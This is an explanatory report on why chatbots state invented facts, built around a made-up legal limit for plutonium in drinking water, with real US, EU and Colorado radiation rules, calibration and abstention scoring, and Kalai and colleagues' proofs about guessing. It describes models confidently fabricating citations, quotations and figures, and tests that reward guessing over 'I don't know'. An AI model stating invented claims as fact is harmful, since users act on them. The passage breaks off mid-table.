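# How reliable are chatbots' factual answers? The example of an invented legal limit for plutonium in drinking water

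## What is an invented factual claim?

An invented factual claim is a specific statement of fact that a chatbot produces without support in any source. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for the legal limit for plutonium in drinking water. The chatbot replies that the limit is 3.2 picocuries per litre (the picocurie is a US unit of radioactivity), under section 141.68 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The unit and Title 40 are real, but the section does not exist, and no federal drinking-water rule sets that figure for plutonium. *Bad to the Bone*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, explains that federal law covers plutonium under a general cap of 15 picocuries per litre on alpha radiation. The question therefore has a *false premise*, namely that plutonium has its own limit.

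Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text from statistical patterns in very large amounts of writing. They state invented claims as confidently as true ones, and people act on them. The programmer Simon Willison reported that by July 2025 a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 168 court cases involving invented material, most famously citations of judgments that no court gave. Such material is usually called "hallucination", though researchers and critics disagree about what the word covers and whether to use it.

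### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. For example, the mathematics magazine Plus says that after "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is", a trained model gives "Malabo" a very high probability.

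A chatbot follows the same procedure when no single continuation stands out. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". Anyone can predict that a surname comes next but not which one, and the best guess is "Smith". Similarly, the wording of the plutonium question makes a number and a unit very likely but does little to determine which number.

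The probabilities come from two stages of training, *pretraining* and *post-training*. Pretraining starts with random weights, the numerical settings that determine the model's output. The training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual token likelier in that place. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example answers, ratings and automatic scores. Developers often use this stage to reduce false statements too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to both stages, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

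When a model answers "from memory", it draws only on what its weights have retained from its training text. A model wrote LLMpedia's encyclopedia article *Maximum Contaminant Level* this way, and the article carries a warning that it may contain hallucinations. Its information box gives the jurisdiction as "Worldwide", although the maximum contaminant level (MCL) is the enforceable limit for a contaminant in US public drinking water.

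With *retrieval*, software first fetches documents from the web or a fixed collection and adds them to the text that the model continues. The answer can then be based on a page that the user can open, but it can also repeat that page's errors. In December 2024, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, gave a release date and plot for *Encanto 2*, a sequel to the Disney film, though no such film was coming. Willison reproduced the answer and followed its links, one of which led to a wiki where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels.

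### Kinds of falsehood

A chatbot that makes up a legal limit for plutonium in drinking water has invented a factual claim, and researchers have recorded real cases in response to very simple questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. None of the three gave the right title or year.

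*Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) describes a closer match to the plutonium case, involving questions about Hungarian regulators. When a question paired an authority's name with a word such as "decision", models tended to give a decision number and a web address in the correct official format, whether or not the record existed. According to the paper, official documents nearly always cite their sources in one fixed pattern, so a question in official language leads the model to reproduce the whole pattern, including a reference number. That would explain the "section 141.68" in the plutonium example.

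A *repeated misconception* is different, because people made the error first. If enough training text names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model may do so too. (Plus got this example by asking ChatGPT for one.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites the TruthfulQA test to illustrate how models reproduce familiar misconceptions, and concludes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Retrieval can introduce the same kind of error. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a Google AI Overview that presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, sometimes after it had published its own corrections.

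An *outdated fact* is a claim that used to be true. In January 2024, Undark (2024) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was about to finalise an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion in drinking water for each of two PFAS, the long-lasting industrial compounds called "forever chemicals". By 10 April, Fortune (2024) was reporting on how water utilities would cope with the new rule. A model whose training text ended in January 2024 could have produced the correct statement that no federal PFAS limit was in force. That statement is now false, because EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* list selected PFAS among the contaminants with enforceable standards.

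In a *misreading*, a document the user supplied contains the right information, but the answer doesn't match it. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that had quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as saying something he had not said. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it.

Misreading a document can turn into inventing its contents. For *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted absurd phrases in documents and asked a model to find them. Given a large batch, the model returned a table of phrases that nobody had planted, including "telepathic squirrel" and "flying pancake", with page numbers and supposed original wording. It found 4 of the 144 planted phrases. In one place where the text had "volcano dance", the table had "disco dance".

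A *lie* needs a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive, such as a waterworks manager who reads a bad test result and announces a good one. Shao holds that chatbot errors arise without any such intent. Alexander came close to the opposite view. His essay, originally titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations", reports that features related to deception are active inside a model while it produces a false answer. Friends talked him out of that title, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide. One reader of the essay added that human brains, too, can respond differently to true and false memories when the person cannot tell them apart. If the deception finding holds up, it shows that a model's internal state differs when it guesses, which is not enough to make the guess a lie.

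*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) sorts errors by whether they recur when someone asks the question again. Myths and outdated facts tend to persist, while random inventions change from one attempt to the next, as the birthdays did. Whether an error recurs is a useful clue to its cause, but doesn't prove it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, and the model presumably hadn't learned the wrong count from any text.

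### Calibration and abstention

Since a false answer can look exactly like a true one, much of the research is about whether a model can attach a useful degree of confidence to its answers. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and the match holds at other confidence levels too. Calibration describes many answers together, so it cannot show whether any single one is right. A model that gets half its answers right and gives every one 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user still cannot tell which half to believe. Telling them apart requires higher confidence on the right answers than on the wrong ones, which Terven and colleagues measure separately.

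*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". A model that always abstains makes no errors and is useless, so the difficulty lies in abstaining on the right questions. Terven and colleagues express the choice as a scoring rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

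p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

which is above zero only when p is greater than τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should abstain. The rule gives a reason to abstain, but a model can follow it only if its estimate of p is roughly correct.

The plutonium question doesn't fit this scheme well. "I don't know" would be a safe reply and far better than an invented section number, but the most helpful reply would correct the question's premise.

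### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Researchers in natural language processing have used the word "hallucination" since about 2017, according to Scott Logic (2024), a software consultancy. At first it mostly meant unfaithfulness to a given text, such as a meeting summary that includes events missing from the transcript. The meaning later broadened to cover chatbots that answer from memory, without such a text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no agreed definition in the field and notes that the share of papers offering one has fallen steadily since 2021.

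Existing definitions classify the same answer differently. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, limits the term to output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter called factuality. Suppose a model repeats from its training text that Sydney is Australia's capital. This is a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second, because the model accurately reproduced a source that was wrong. *HalluLens* defends the distinction by arguing that the two problems need different remedies and tests.

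Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking online claims, has a similar complaint about everyday usage, and in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) he calls the term "hallucination" "nearly worthless". He says it first referred to something strange, claims made up out of nothing, and people then stretched it to cover any error or imperfect summary. His example is a question about a photograph of Shirley Slade, which Google's AI mode sometimes answered wrongly. Willison comments that the wrong answers were not hallucinations, because they correctly summarised web pages that contained misinformation. In December 2024 readers had made the same objection to Willison's own use of the word for *Encanto 2*. He agreed then that the model had done its job of summarising, but still applied the word to the system as a whole, because Google's product had given its users false information.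 De Vries repeats a more extreme view from the writer Tante, that everything a language model generates is a hallucination and some of it happens to be true. That may be a fair description of the mechanism, but it leaves no word for the difference between a false legal limit and a real one.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. One of them quotes a review by the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch that calls it "honest lying". The term fits invented claims better than "hallucination" does, because a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot's error is closer to a false memory. Another reader distrusts the change as a way to make an old fault sound better. *Rethinking Hallucinations* and Terven and colleagues apply "confabulation" only to arbitrary errors,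 so it would not cover Sydney.

Alexander proposes his own term, "shameless guesses". As a schoolboy he guessed on multiple-choice tests, but he never wrote "John Smith" as the answer to a history question, although the name would have been right once in a while. Embarrassment stopped him, and a model has no comparable restraint. He argues that students guess too, so hallucination is not a bizarre, inhuman failure which proves that models are blind pattern-matchers. The weak point in his argument is the claim that training does not punish wrong guesses. As his readers pointed out, pretraining penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so bad guesses are penalised. However, pretraining does not give the model the option of leaving the answer blank.

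Other critics care more about blame. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recommends the term "bullshitting". *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post on Alexander's essay, calls "hallucination" a marketing masterstroke because people usually aren't responsible for their hallucinations.

From here on, *factual error* means any false statement about the world in a model's answer, whatever its cause. *Invented claim* keeps the narrower meaning given at the start, which is close to Caulfield's original sense of "hallucination". This report uses that older word only where a source does. Neither term depends on a view about what a model knows or intends. The narrower term is useful when checking an answer because it separates claims that have a source from claims that don't. A reader can find and judge the text behind the claim about Sydney or the outdated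 one about PFAS, but a search for section 141.68, the supposed source of the plutonium limit, turns up nothing.

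## What limit does the law set for plutonium in drinking water?

US federal law has no separate limit for plutonium in drinking water. Its general limit on alpha radiation, 15 picocuries per litre (pCi/L), covers most plutonium isotopes (forms of the element that differ in mass). Plutonium-241 mainly emits beta particles, so it falls under a limit on the yearly radiation dose a person may receive from drinking the water.

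### The federal rule

Both limits are in section 141.66 of Title 40, two numbers away from the invented section 141.68. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum contaminant levels for radionuclides* (2024) sets an MCL of 15 pCi/L for gross alpha particle activity, which is the total alpha radiation in a water sample from all elements, including radium-226, except radon and uranium.

The word "plutonium" does not appear in the section, so a reader who searches for it could easily conclude that federal law does not limit it. Plutonium falls under the limit because it emits alpha particles and is not one of the two exclusions. *Regulations and Advisories*, a chapter of a draft US government profile of plutonium, describes the limit as covering total alpha emitters "including plutonium". *Sixty-Day Notice of Intent to File Suit* (2007), a legal letter from the Institute for Energy and Environmental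 Research (IEER), lists plutonium-238, -239, -240 and -242 among the isotopes the limit covers.

Because the limit applies to a total, the amount of plutonium it allows depends on what else is in the water. Radium-226 and radium-228 also have a combined limit of 5 pCi/L. IEER points out that if radium-226 alone reaches that level, only 10 pCi/L remains for plutonium. Someone who believes the limit for plutonium alone is 15 pCi/L would pass water containing 12 pCi/L of plutonium-239 and 5 pCi/L of radium-226, although the total of 17 pCi/L exceeds the legal limit. A gross alpha reading also does not show how much plutonium the water contains, if any. The approved laboratory methods in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analytical methods for radioactivity* include evaporating the sample and measuring the alpha radiation from the residue, which does not identify the elements.

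By law, plutonium-241 and all other man-made beta and photon emitters in drinking water may together deliver a radiation dose of no more than 4 millirem a year to the whole body or any organ. (The millirem is a US unit of radiation dose, and 100 millirem equal 1 millisievert, or mSv, the international unit.) To apply this limit, a water system needs to know what concentration of each isotope would deliver 4 millirem a year. EPA's *Derived Concentrations (pCi/l) of Beta and Photon Emitters in Drinking Water* (2015) lists these concentrations for 179 isotopes, including 300 pCi/L for plutonium-241.

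That is twenty times the alpha figure, but it is the limit for plutonium-241 only when the water contains no other man-made beta or photon emitter, so presenting it as "the plutonium limit" would also be misleading. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Title 35*, a state version of the federal rule, explains that such figures are used to calculate what fraction of the 4 millirem allowance each isotope uses up. Water with 150 pCi/L of plutonium-241 would use half of the allowance. Adding 4 pCi/L of strontium-90, whose limit on its own is 8 pCi/L, would use the other half.

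In July 2024 EPA published a list of all 94 national drinking-water regulations. It has one entry for alpha emitters, one for beta emitters and none for plutonium. The alpha entry gives a limit of 15 pCi/L and an unenforceable goal of zero. EPA sets such goals at a level with no known or expected harm to health, plus a margin of safety. A chatbot that mistook the goal for the limit would tell its user that the law allows no plutonium.

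Under EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Radionuclides; Final Rule* (2000), the limit applies only to community water systems, so it does not protect a household with its own well.

### The proposal for a limit 100 times lower

In August 2005 IEER, a US research group, asked EPA to lower the limit for plutonium and similar elements from 15 to 0.15 pCi/L. The proposed limit would apply to the combined total of long-lived alpha emitters heavier than uranium, which include most plutonium isotopes, americium-241 and neptunium-237.

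EPA issued the alpha limit in 1976, when it estimated doses with a handbook from 1959. The handbook's method gave a bone dose of about 1.8 millirem a year for a person drinking water with 15 pCi/L of plutonium-239, below the 4 millirem that EPA allowed from man-made beta and photon emitters. Later research found that plutonium collects near the surface of bone, close to sensitive cells, rather than spreading evenly, and that each unit swallowed delivers a much larger dose there. EPA accepted the new science in its guidance from 1988 onwards but did not change the drinking-water limit. Using EPA's dose figures from 2002, IEER calculated that the dose to the bone surface was about 100 times the old estimate for bone, and concluded that the limit should fall by the same factor.

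Multiplying 1.8 millirem by 100 gives 180 millirem a year, far above 4. On those numbers, a limit about 45 times lower would be enough to bring the dose down to 4 millirem. Lowering the limit by IEER's factor of 100 would bring the dose back to 1.8 millirem.

The argument also depends on what EPA intended in 1976. IEER acknowledges that the agency did not explicitly consider plutonium then, but infers from EPA's general statements about man-made radioactivity that 4 millirem was the aim for alpha emitters too. Colorado provides some independent support for this reading. State regulators there had once used the 1976 methods to set a plutonium standard of 15 pCi/L, which they described as consistent with a goal of staying below 4 millirem a year.

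IEER knew of no public water system with more than 0.15 pCi/L of these isotopes, so it expected the change to cost little beyond some initial sampling near nuclear sites. The change was meant as a preventive measure. The US Department of Energy was leaving waste containing plutonium in buried tanks near rivers such as the Savannah, and IEER feared that a lax drinking-water limit would let the department call a contaminated site clean.

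EPA promised to consider the report in its next review of the radionuclide limits. An agency spokesman said EPA saw no compelling reason to change the rule without significant new information, according to EPOnline's trade news report *EPA Should Update Drinking Water Standard for Plutonium*. The law requires a review at least every six years. In January 2007, IEER's lawyer gave notice that the group would sue because the deadline had passed in December 2006.

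EPA kept the limit in every later review. It named four regulations as candidates for revision in March 2010 and eight in January 2017, but none of them concerned radioactivity. In July 2024 it named none, and it did not examine the alpha limit in detail, because its radiation office was already reviewing the health effects of alpha and beta emitters. That decision left the legal limit at 15 pCi/L without answering IEER's scientific argument.

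Even EPA's own proposals do not change a limit until the agency makes them final. In May 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA proposed to withdraw its limits for several PFAS, two years after issuing them. A chatbot that read about the proposal and said the limits were gone would make the same kind of error as one that gave 0.15 pCi/L as the federal limit for plutonium.

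### Official figures that are not the federal limit

The number 0.15 is more misleading than most because it is an official standard for plutonium in Colorado. The Colorado Water Quality Control Commission's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority and Purpose* records that the state adopted it for plutonium and americium in surface water after a hearing in December 1996. The Code of Colorado Regulations has the same figure for groundwater. Both standards are binding, but they apply to rivers, lakes and aquifers, whereas the federal limit applies to the water that a public system delivers.

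Colorado's regulators derived 0.15 pCi/L from an acceptable cancer risk of one in a million, whereas IEER derived it from a dose to bone. IEER describes Colorado's figure as the risk from drinking two litres of water a day for 30 years. Since Colorado's method treats risk as proportional to the amount of plutonium swallowed, 15 pCi/L would correspond to a risk of about one in ten thousand.

Until the 1996 hearing, Colorado had a surface-water standard specifically for plutonium, set at 15 pCi/L. So the statement "the limit for plutonium is 15 pCi/L" was once true of Colorado's rivers, though it has never accurately described the federal rule.

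Published texts blur these differences. IEER's newsletter put the heading "Colorado's Drinking Water Standard for Plutonium" on a box that describes the surface-water standard, and the title of its article refers to maximum contaminant levels (MCLs) "for plutonium". EPOnline writes of the current MCL "for plutonium and related radioactive pollutants". This shorthand is reasonable in context, but a model that learns from such phrases, or a search tool that retrieves them, could draw on respectable sources for the false premise that plutonium has its own federal limit.

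The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/51/Euratom* (2013) gives a concentration of 0.6 becquerels per litre (Bq/L) for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 in drinking water. The directive is binding on member states, but this figure is a *derived concentration*, a value used to screen water against a benchmark dose of 0.1 mSv a year from the radioactive substances in the water that the directive counts. An authority divides the measured concentration of each isotope by its derived concentration and adds up the results. If the sum is 1 or less, the authority may assume that the water meets the benchmark and need not investigate further. A higher sum leads to further assessment but does not by itself make the water illegal.

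The World Health Organization also publishes guidance levels for individual radioactive isotopes in drinking water. These levels are advice to governments and become law only if a country adopts them.

US emergency guidance is another source of confusion. EPA has issued Protective Action Guides to help officials decide whether people can drink contaminated water for a limited time after a nuclear accident. Sandia National Laboratories analysed how to calculate the matching concentrations, called Derived Response Levels. These are planning figures for a temporary situation. According to EPA's *What federal standards exist that address radiation in drinking water?*, the ordinary 4-millirem limit assumes that people drink the water for 70 years. Someone who mistook an emergency level for the ordinary limit could accept contamination that the law normally prohibits.

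### What a dose calculation can and cannot show

Comparing these figures requires a common unit. One picocurie is 2.22 radioactive decays per minute, by the definition in the Code of Colorado Regulations, which is 0.037 decays per second. A becquerel is one decay per second. The federal alpha limit is therefore

15 pCi/L × 0.037 = 0.555 Bq/L.

An adult who drinks two litres a day drinks 730 litres a year, the amount that the EU directive assumes. At the federal limit, with plutonium-239 as the only alpha emitter, that person would swallow about 405 becquerels a year. Turning this into a dose requires a *dose coefficient*, the number of sieverts that an adult receives for each becquerel swallowed. The directive's own numbers imply one. If 0.6 Bq/L gives 0.1 mSv at 730 litres a year, the coefficient is

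0.0001 Sv ÷ (730 × 0.6 Bq) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ Sv/Bq.

Multiplying the coefficient by 405 becquerels gives about 0.09 mSv a year. A coefficient of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ would give 0.10 mSv, so both round to 0.1 mSv.

This makes the US limit for alpha emitters almost equal to the EU screening value of 16 pCi/L. IEER's claim that the US limit is 100 times too high is based on a different measure of dose. The EU's dose is an average over the whole body, weighted by how sensitive each organ is. IEER calculated the dose to the bone surface alone, where plutonium does the most damage, and compared it with a stricter ceiling. Even the whole-body dose of 0.09 mSv (9 millirem) is more than twice the 4 millirem that IEER thinks EPA intended. So IEER has a point on either measure, though the excess is much smaller on the EU's.

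The same calculation reveals gross errors. Suppose a chatbot writes nanocuries instead of picocuries, giving a limit a thousand times too high. Water at that level would deliver about 90 mSv a year. *Regulations and Advisories* lists 5 rem, or 50 mSv, as a yearly whole-body limit for people who work with radiation, and no regulator would let the public receive nearly twice that from tap water.

The table below applies the calculation to five concentrations, on the assumption that all the radioactivity comes from plutonium-239.

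| Concentration | In Bq/L | Adult dose per year | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 pCi/L | 555 | about 90 mSv | The federal alpha limit with a thousandfold error |
| 16 pCi/L | 0.6 | 0.1 mSv | The EU screening value for plutonium-239 and -240 |
| 15 pCi/L | 0.555 | about 0.09 mSv | The US federal limit on total alpha radiation |
| 3.2 pCi/L | 0.118 | about 0.02 mSv | The invented limit in the plutonium example |
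| 0.15 pCi/L | 0.0056 | about 0.0009 mSv | Colorado's surface-water standard, and IEER's proposed federal limit |

The invented figure of 3.2 pCi/L passes this test easily. It gives a dose somewhat below the EU benchmark, where a cautious regulator might set a limit. Colorado's real standard looks stranger because it corresponds to less than a hundredth of that benchmark. Anyone who judged by plausibility alone might well accept the invented figure and doubt the real one. A dose calculation can show that a number would be absurd as a limit, but only the legal text can show whether a legislature or an agency ever adopted it.

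### Five wrong answers

The answers in the next table are made-up examples, not quotations from a chatbot. Some contain a correct number, and the last contains no number. An answer can also combine several of these errors, for instance by attributing Colorado's figure to EPA. A good answer would say that there is no separate federal limit for plutonium, that alpha-emitting plutonium counts towards the 15 pCi/L total, and that plutonium-241 counts towards the 4-millirem dose limit.

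| Constructed wrong answer | Kind of error | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| "The federal limit for plutonium is 3.2 pCi/L, under 40 CFR 141.68." | A number from nowhere | No federal drinking-water rule has this figure, and the section does not exist. The radionuclide limits are in section 141.66. |
| "EPA limits plutonium in drinking water to 0.15 pCi/L." | A proposal stated as law | IEER asked for this limit in 2005, and EPA has not adopted it. |
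| "Under US law, drinking water may contain up to 0.6 Bq/L of plutonium." | Another jurisdiction's figure | This is the EU's screening value for plutonium-239 and -240. It has no force in the United States. |
| "Plutonium has its own federal limit of 15 pCi/L." | The right number with the wrong scope | Plutonium shares the 15 pCi/L with radium-226 and other alpha emitters. Plutonium-241 falls under the dose limit instead. |
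| "Plutonium in drinking water is unregulated in the United States." | A missing entry taken for a missing rule | Plutonium has no limit of its own, but the alpha and beta limits cover it in community water systems. |

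## Why does a language model give a number when it does not know one?

A language model gives a number because the wording of the question makes one likely, and its training does little to stop it from guessing when it has no basis for any particular figure. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate text whose writers mostly knew the facts they stated. Developers then compare finished models on tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know." The plutonium question is harder still because no number could be right.

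### The wording of the question

Official writing about drinking water tends to name a contaminant and then give a number and a unit, as it does for radium and PFAS. A model trained on many such sentences will give a high probability to a number after "the EPA limit for plutonium is", even if its training text never mentioned such a limit.

This can make the correct reply unlikely to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of 2% to each of 45 different numbers and 10% to "not", the first word of "not set separately". "Not" is five times as likely as any single number, but the numbers add up to 90%. Software that picks at random according to these probabilities will print a number nine times out of ten.

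Chatbots can also invent meanings for abbreviations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots all gave wrong answers when asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials did not match.

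The wording explains why a false answer takes the form of a figure with a unit, but not why the model fails to begin with "There is no separate limit" instead. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the way pretraining fits a model to the whole distribution of human text. Their argument would apply equally to a system that produced complete answers at once. They think the popular picture of an autocomplete program continuing from an unlucky opening misses the main cause, since people also produce one word at a time.

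### Why pretraining leads to errors

Pretraining shows the model what people wrote, without labels for true and false. Labels alone would not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues compare it to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn a pet's birthday from its photograph, because nothing in the picture depends on the date. Similarly, a model soon learns spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern that it could learn.

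To make this precise, they connect two tasks: generating statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model which does badly at judging must also make errors when it generates. The proof uses these quantities:

- *E* is the set of plausible but false texts and *V* is the set of valid ones. |E| and |V| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
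- *p* is the probability distribution of the training text, which the proof takes to be free of errors. *q* is the model's own distribution, so q(x) is the probability that the model generates the text x.
- *e* is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.
- *m* is the misclassification rate on a test. Half the test examples come from the training distribution, and half are random picks from E. The model "accepts" a text as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of examples that it wrongly accepts or rejects is m.
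- *δ* is the mismatch between model and training text. It is the difference between the total probability that q gives to the accepted texts and the total that p gives to them.

The result is

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

When false texts far outnumber valid ones and the mismatch is small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. The first is accepting a false text. Such a text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

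Suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If the mismatch is small, the model gives about 30% of its own probability to texts that it rejects. Only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid texts, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must go to false texts.

A single birthday shows the inequality at work. Take a person whose birthday is missing from the model's training data, although people who write about this person always give the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. A model with no information might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It fails on the valid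 half of the test and succeeds on the other half, which makes m equal to 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The inequality gives

e ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − 0 = 0.995.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

### Facts that appear only once

In a related theorem, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the *singleton rate*. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

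Facts seen once help predict errors on facts never seen because they indicate how much the training set has missed. A training set might contain ten birthday statements, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each from the obituaries of two people whom no other statement mentions. The singleton rate is then 2/10, or 20%. If we remove one statement at a time, the other nine still mention the same person when that person is Einstein or Curie, but not when the statement comes from an obituary. So if someone drew a further statement from the same source, there would be about a 20% chance that it concerned a person absent from the training set. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this method of estimation.

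The full statement contains corrections that the 20% rule of thumb leaves out:

e ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, with s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. With ten training examples there is no guaranteed minimum, so the small example above shows the idea behind the theorem but doesn't satisfy its conditions.

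The theorem also helps explain why models rarely get country capitals wrong. Nearly every capital appears many times in the training text, so s is close to zero. A model is more likely to get an obscure state standard wrong if it appears in only one document, like a birthday mentioned only in an obituary.

Some errors have nothing to do with how rare a fact is. Models often invent citations, even though scholarly works usually appear in many places, such as reference lists, library catalogues and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is a clearer example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering,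 spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

### What the proof assumes

The proof makes several assumptions that don't always hold in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. For example, the proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, whereas real training text contains many. It also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training text.

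The theorem about facts seen once also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of legal limits, because a model that knows the limits for similar contaminants, and how dangerous plutonium is, can rule out many absurd figures. As the dose calculation for 3.2 pCi/L showed, that knowledge may make an invented figure more believable rather than lead to the correct one.

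The most important assumption is that δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a weak form of calibration. It concerns the model's probabilities for whole texts, not the confidence that a chatbot states to its user. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards the model for giving the training text a high probability. If the accepted texts had too small a share of the model's total probability, raising all of their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's training score. Training therefore tends to bring the two totals together. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model using scores for its answers.

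A chatbot does not have to keep δ small, so invented claims are not inevitable. In the birthday example, suppose that the model always replies "I don't know". It accepts that reply and rejects every date. The model gives the accepted reply a probability of 1, while the training text gives it 0, so δ is 1. The inequality becomes

e ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 0.005 − 1 = −0.005,

which sets no minimum at all, and the model indeed makes no errors.

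Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system of this type, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been through pretraining.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the less hopeful view that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. That is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot that tries to answer most questions. The database example shows only that a system can avoid errors by answering very few questions. Other theorists, cited by Kalai and colleagues, have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to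 produce the full range of valid output. The practical question is therefore how many useful answers a chatbot must give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

### How tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its chance of being right is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns

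0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance is better than silence. This holds whatever the model's beliefs are, as long as it gives some answer a chance of being correct.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer lose L, and an abstention earn 0. If c is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

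c − (1 − c)L.

This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model scores better by abstaining. The same guess scores −0.4 at t = 0.5, where the penalty is 1, and −6 at t = 0.9, where the penalty is 9. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which doesn't follow from its own formula. The 2026 version gives 3.) Terven and colleagues' scoring rule is equivalent, because dividing its rewards by 1 − τ, where τ is their threshold, gives the same 1 for a right answer and the same penalty for a wrong one.

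Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem using two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table below gives right answers minus wrong answers, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
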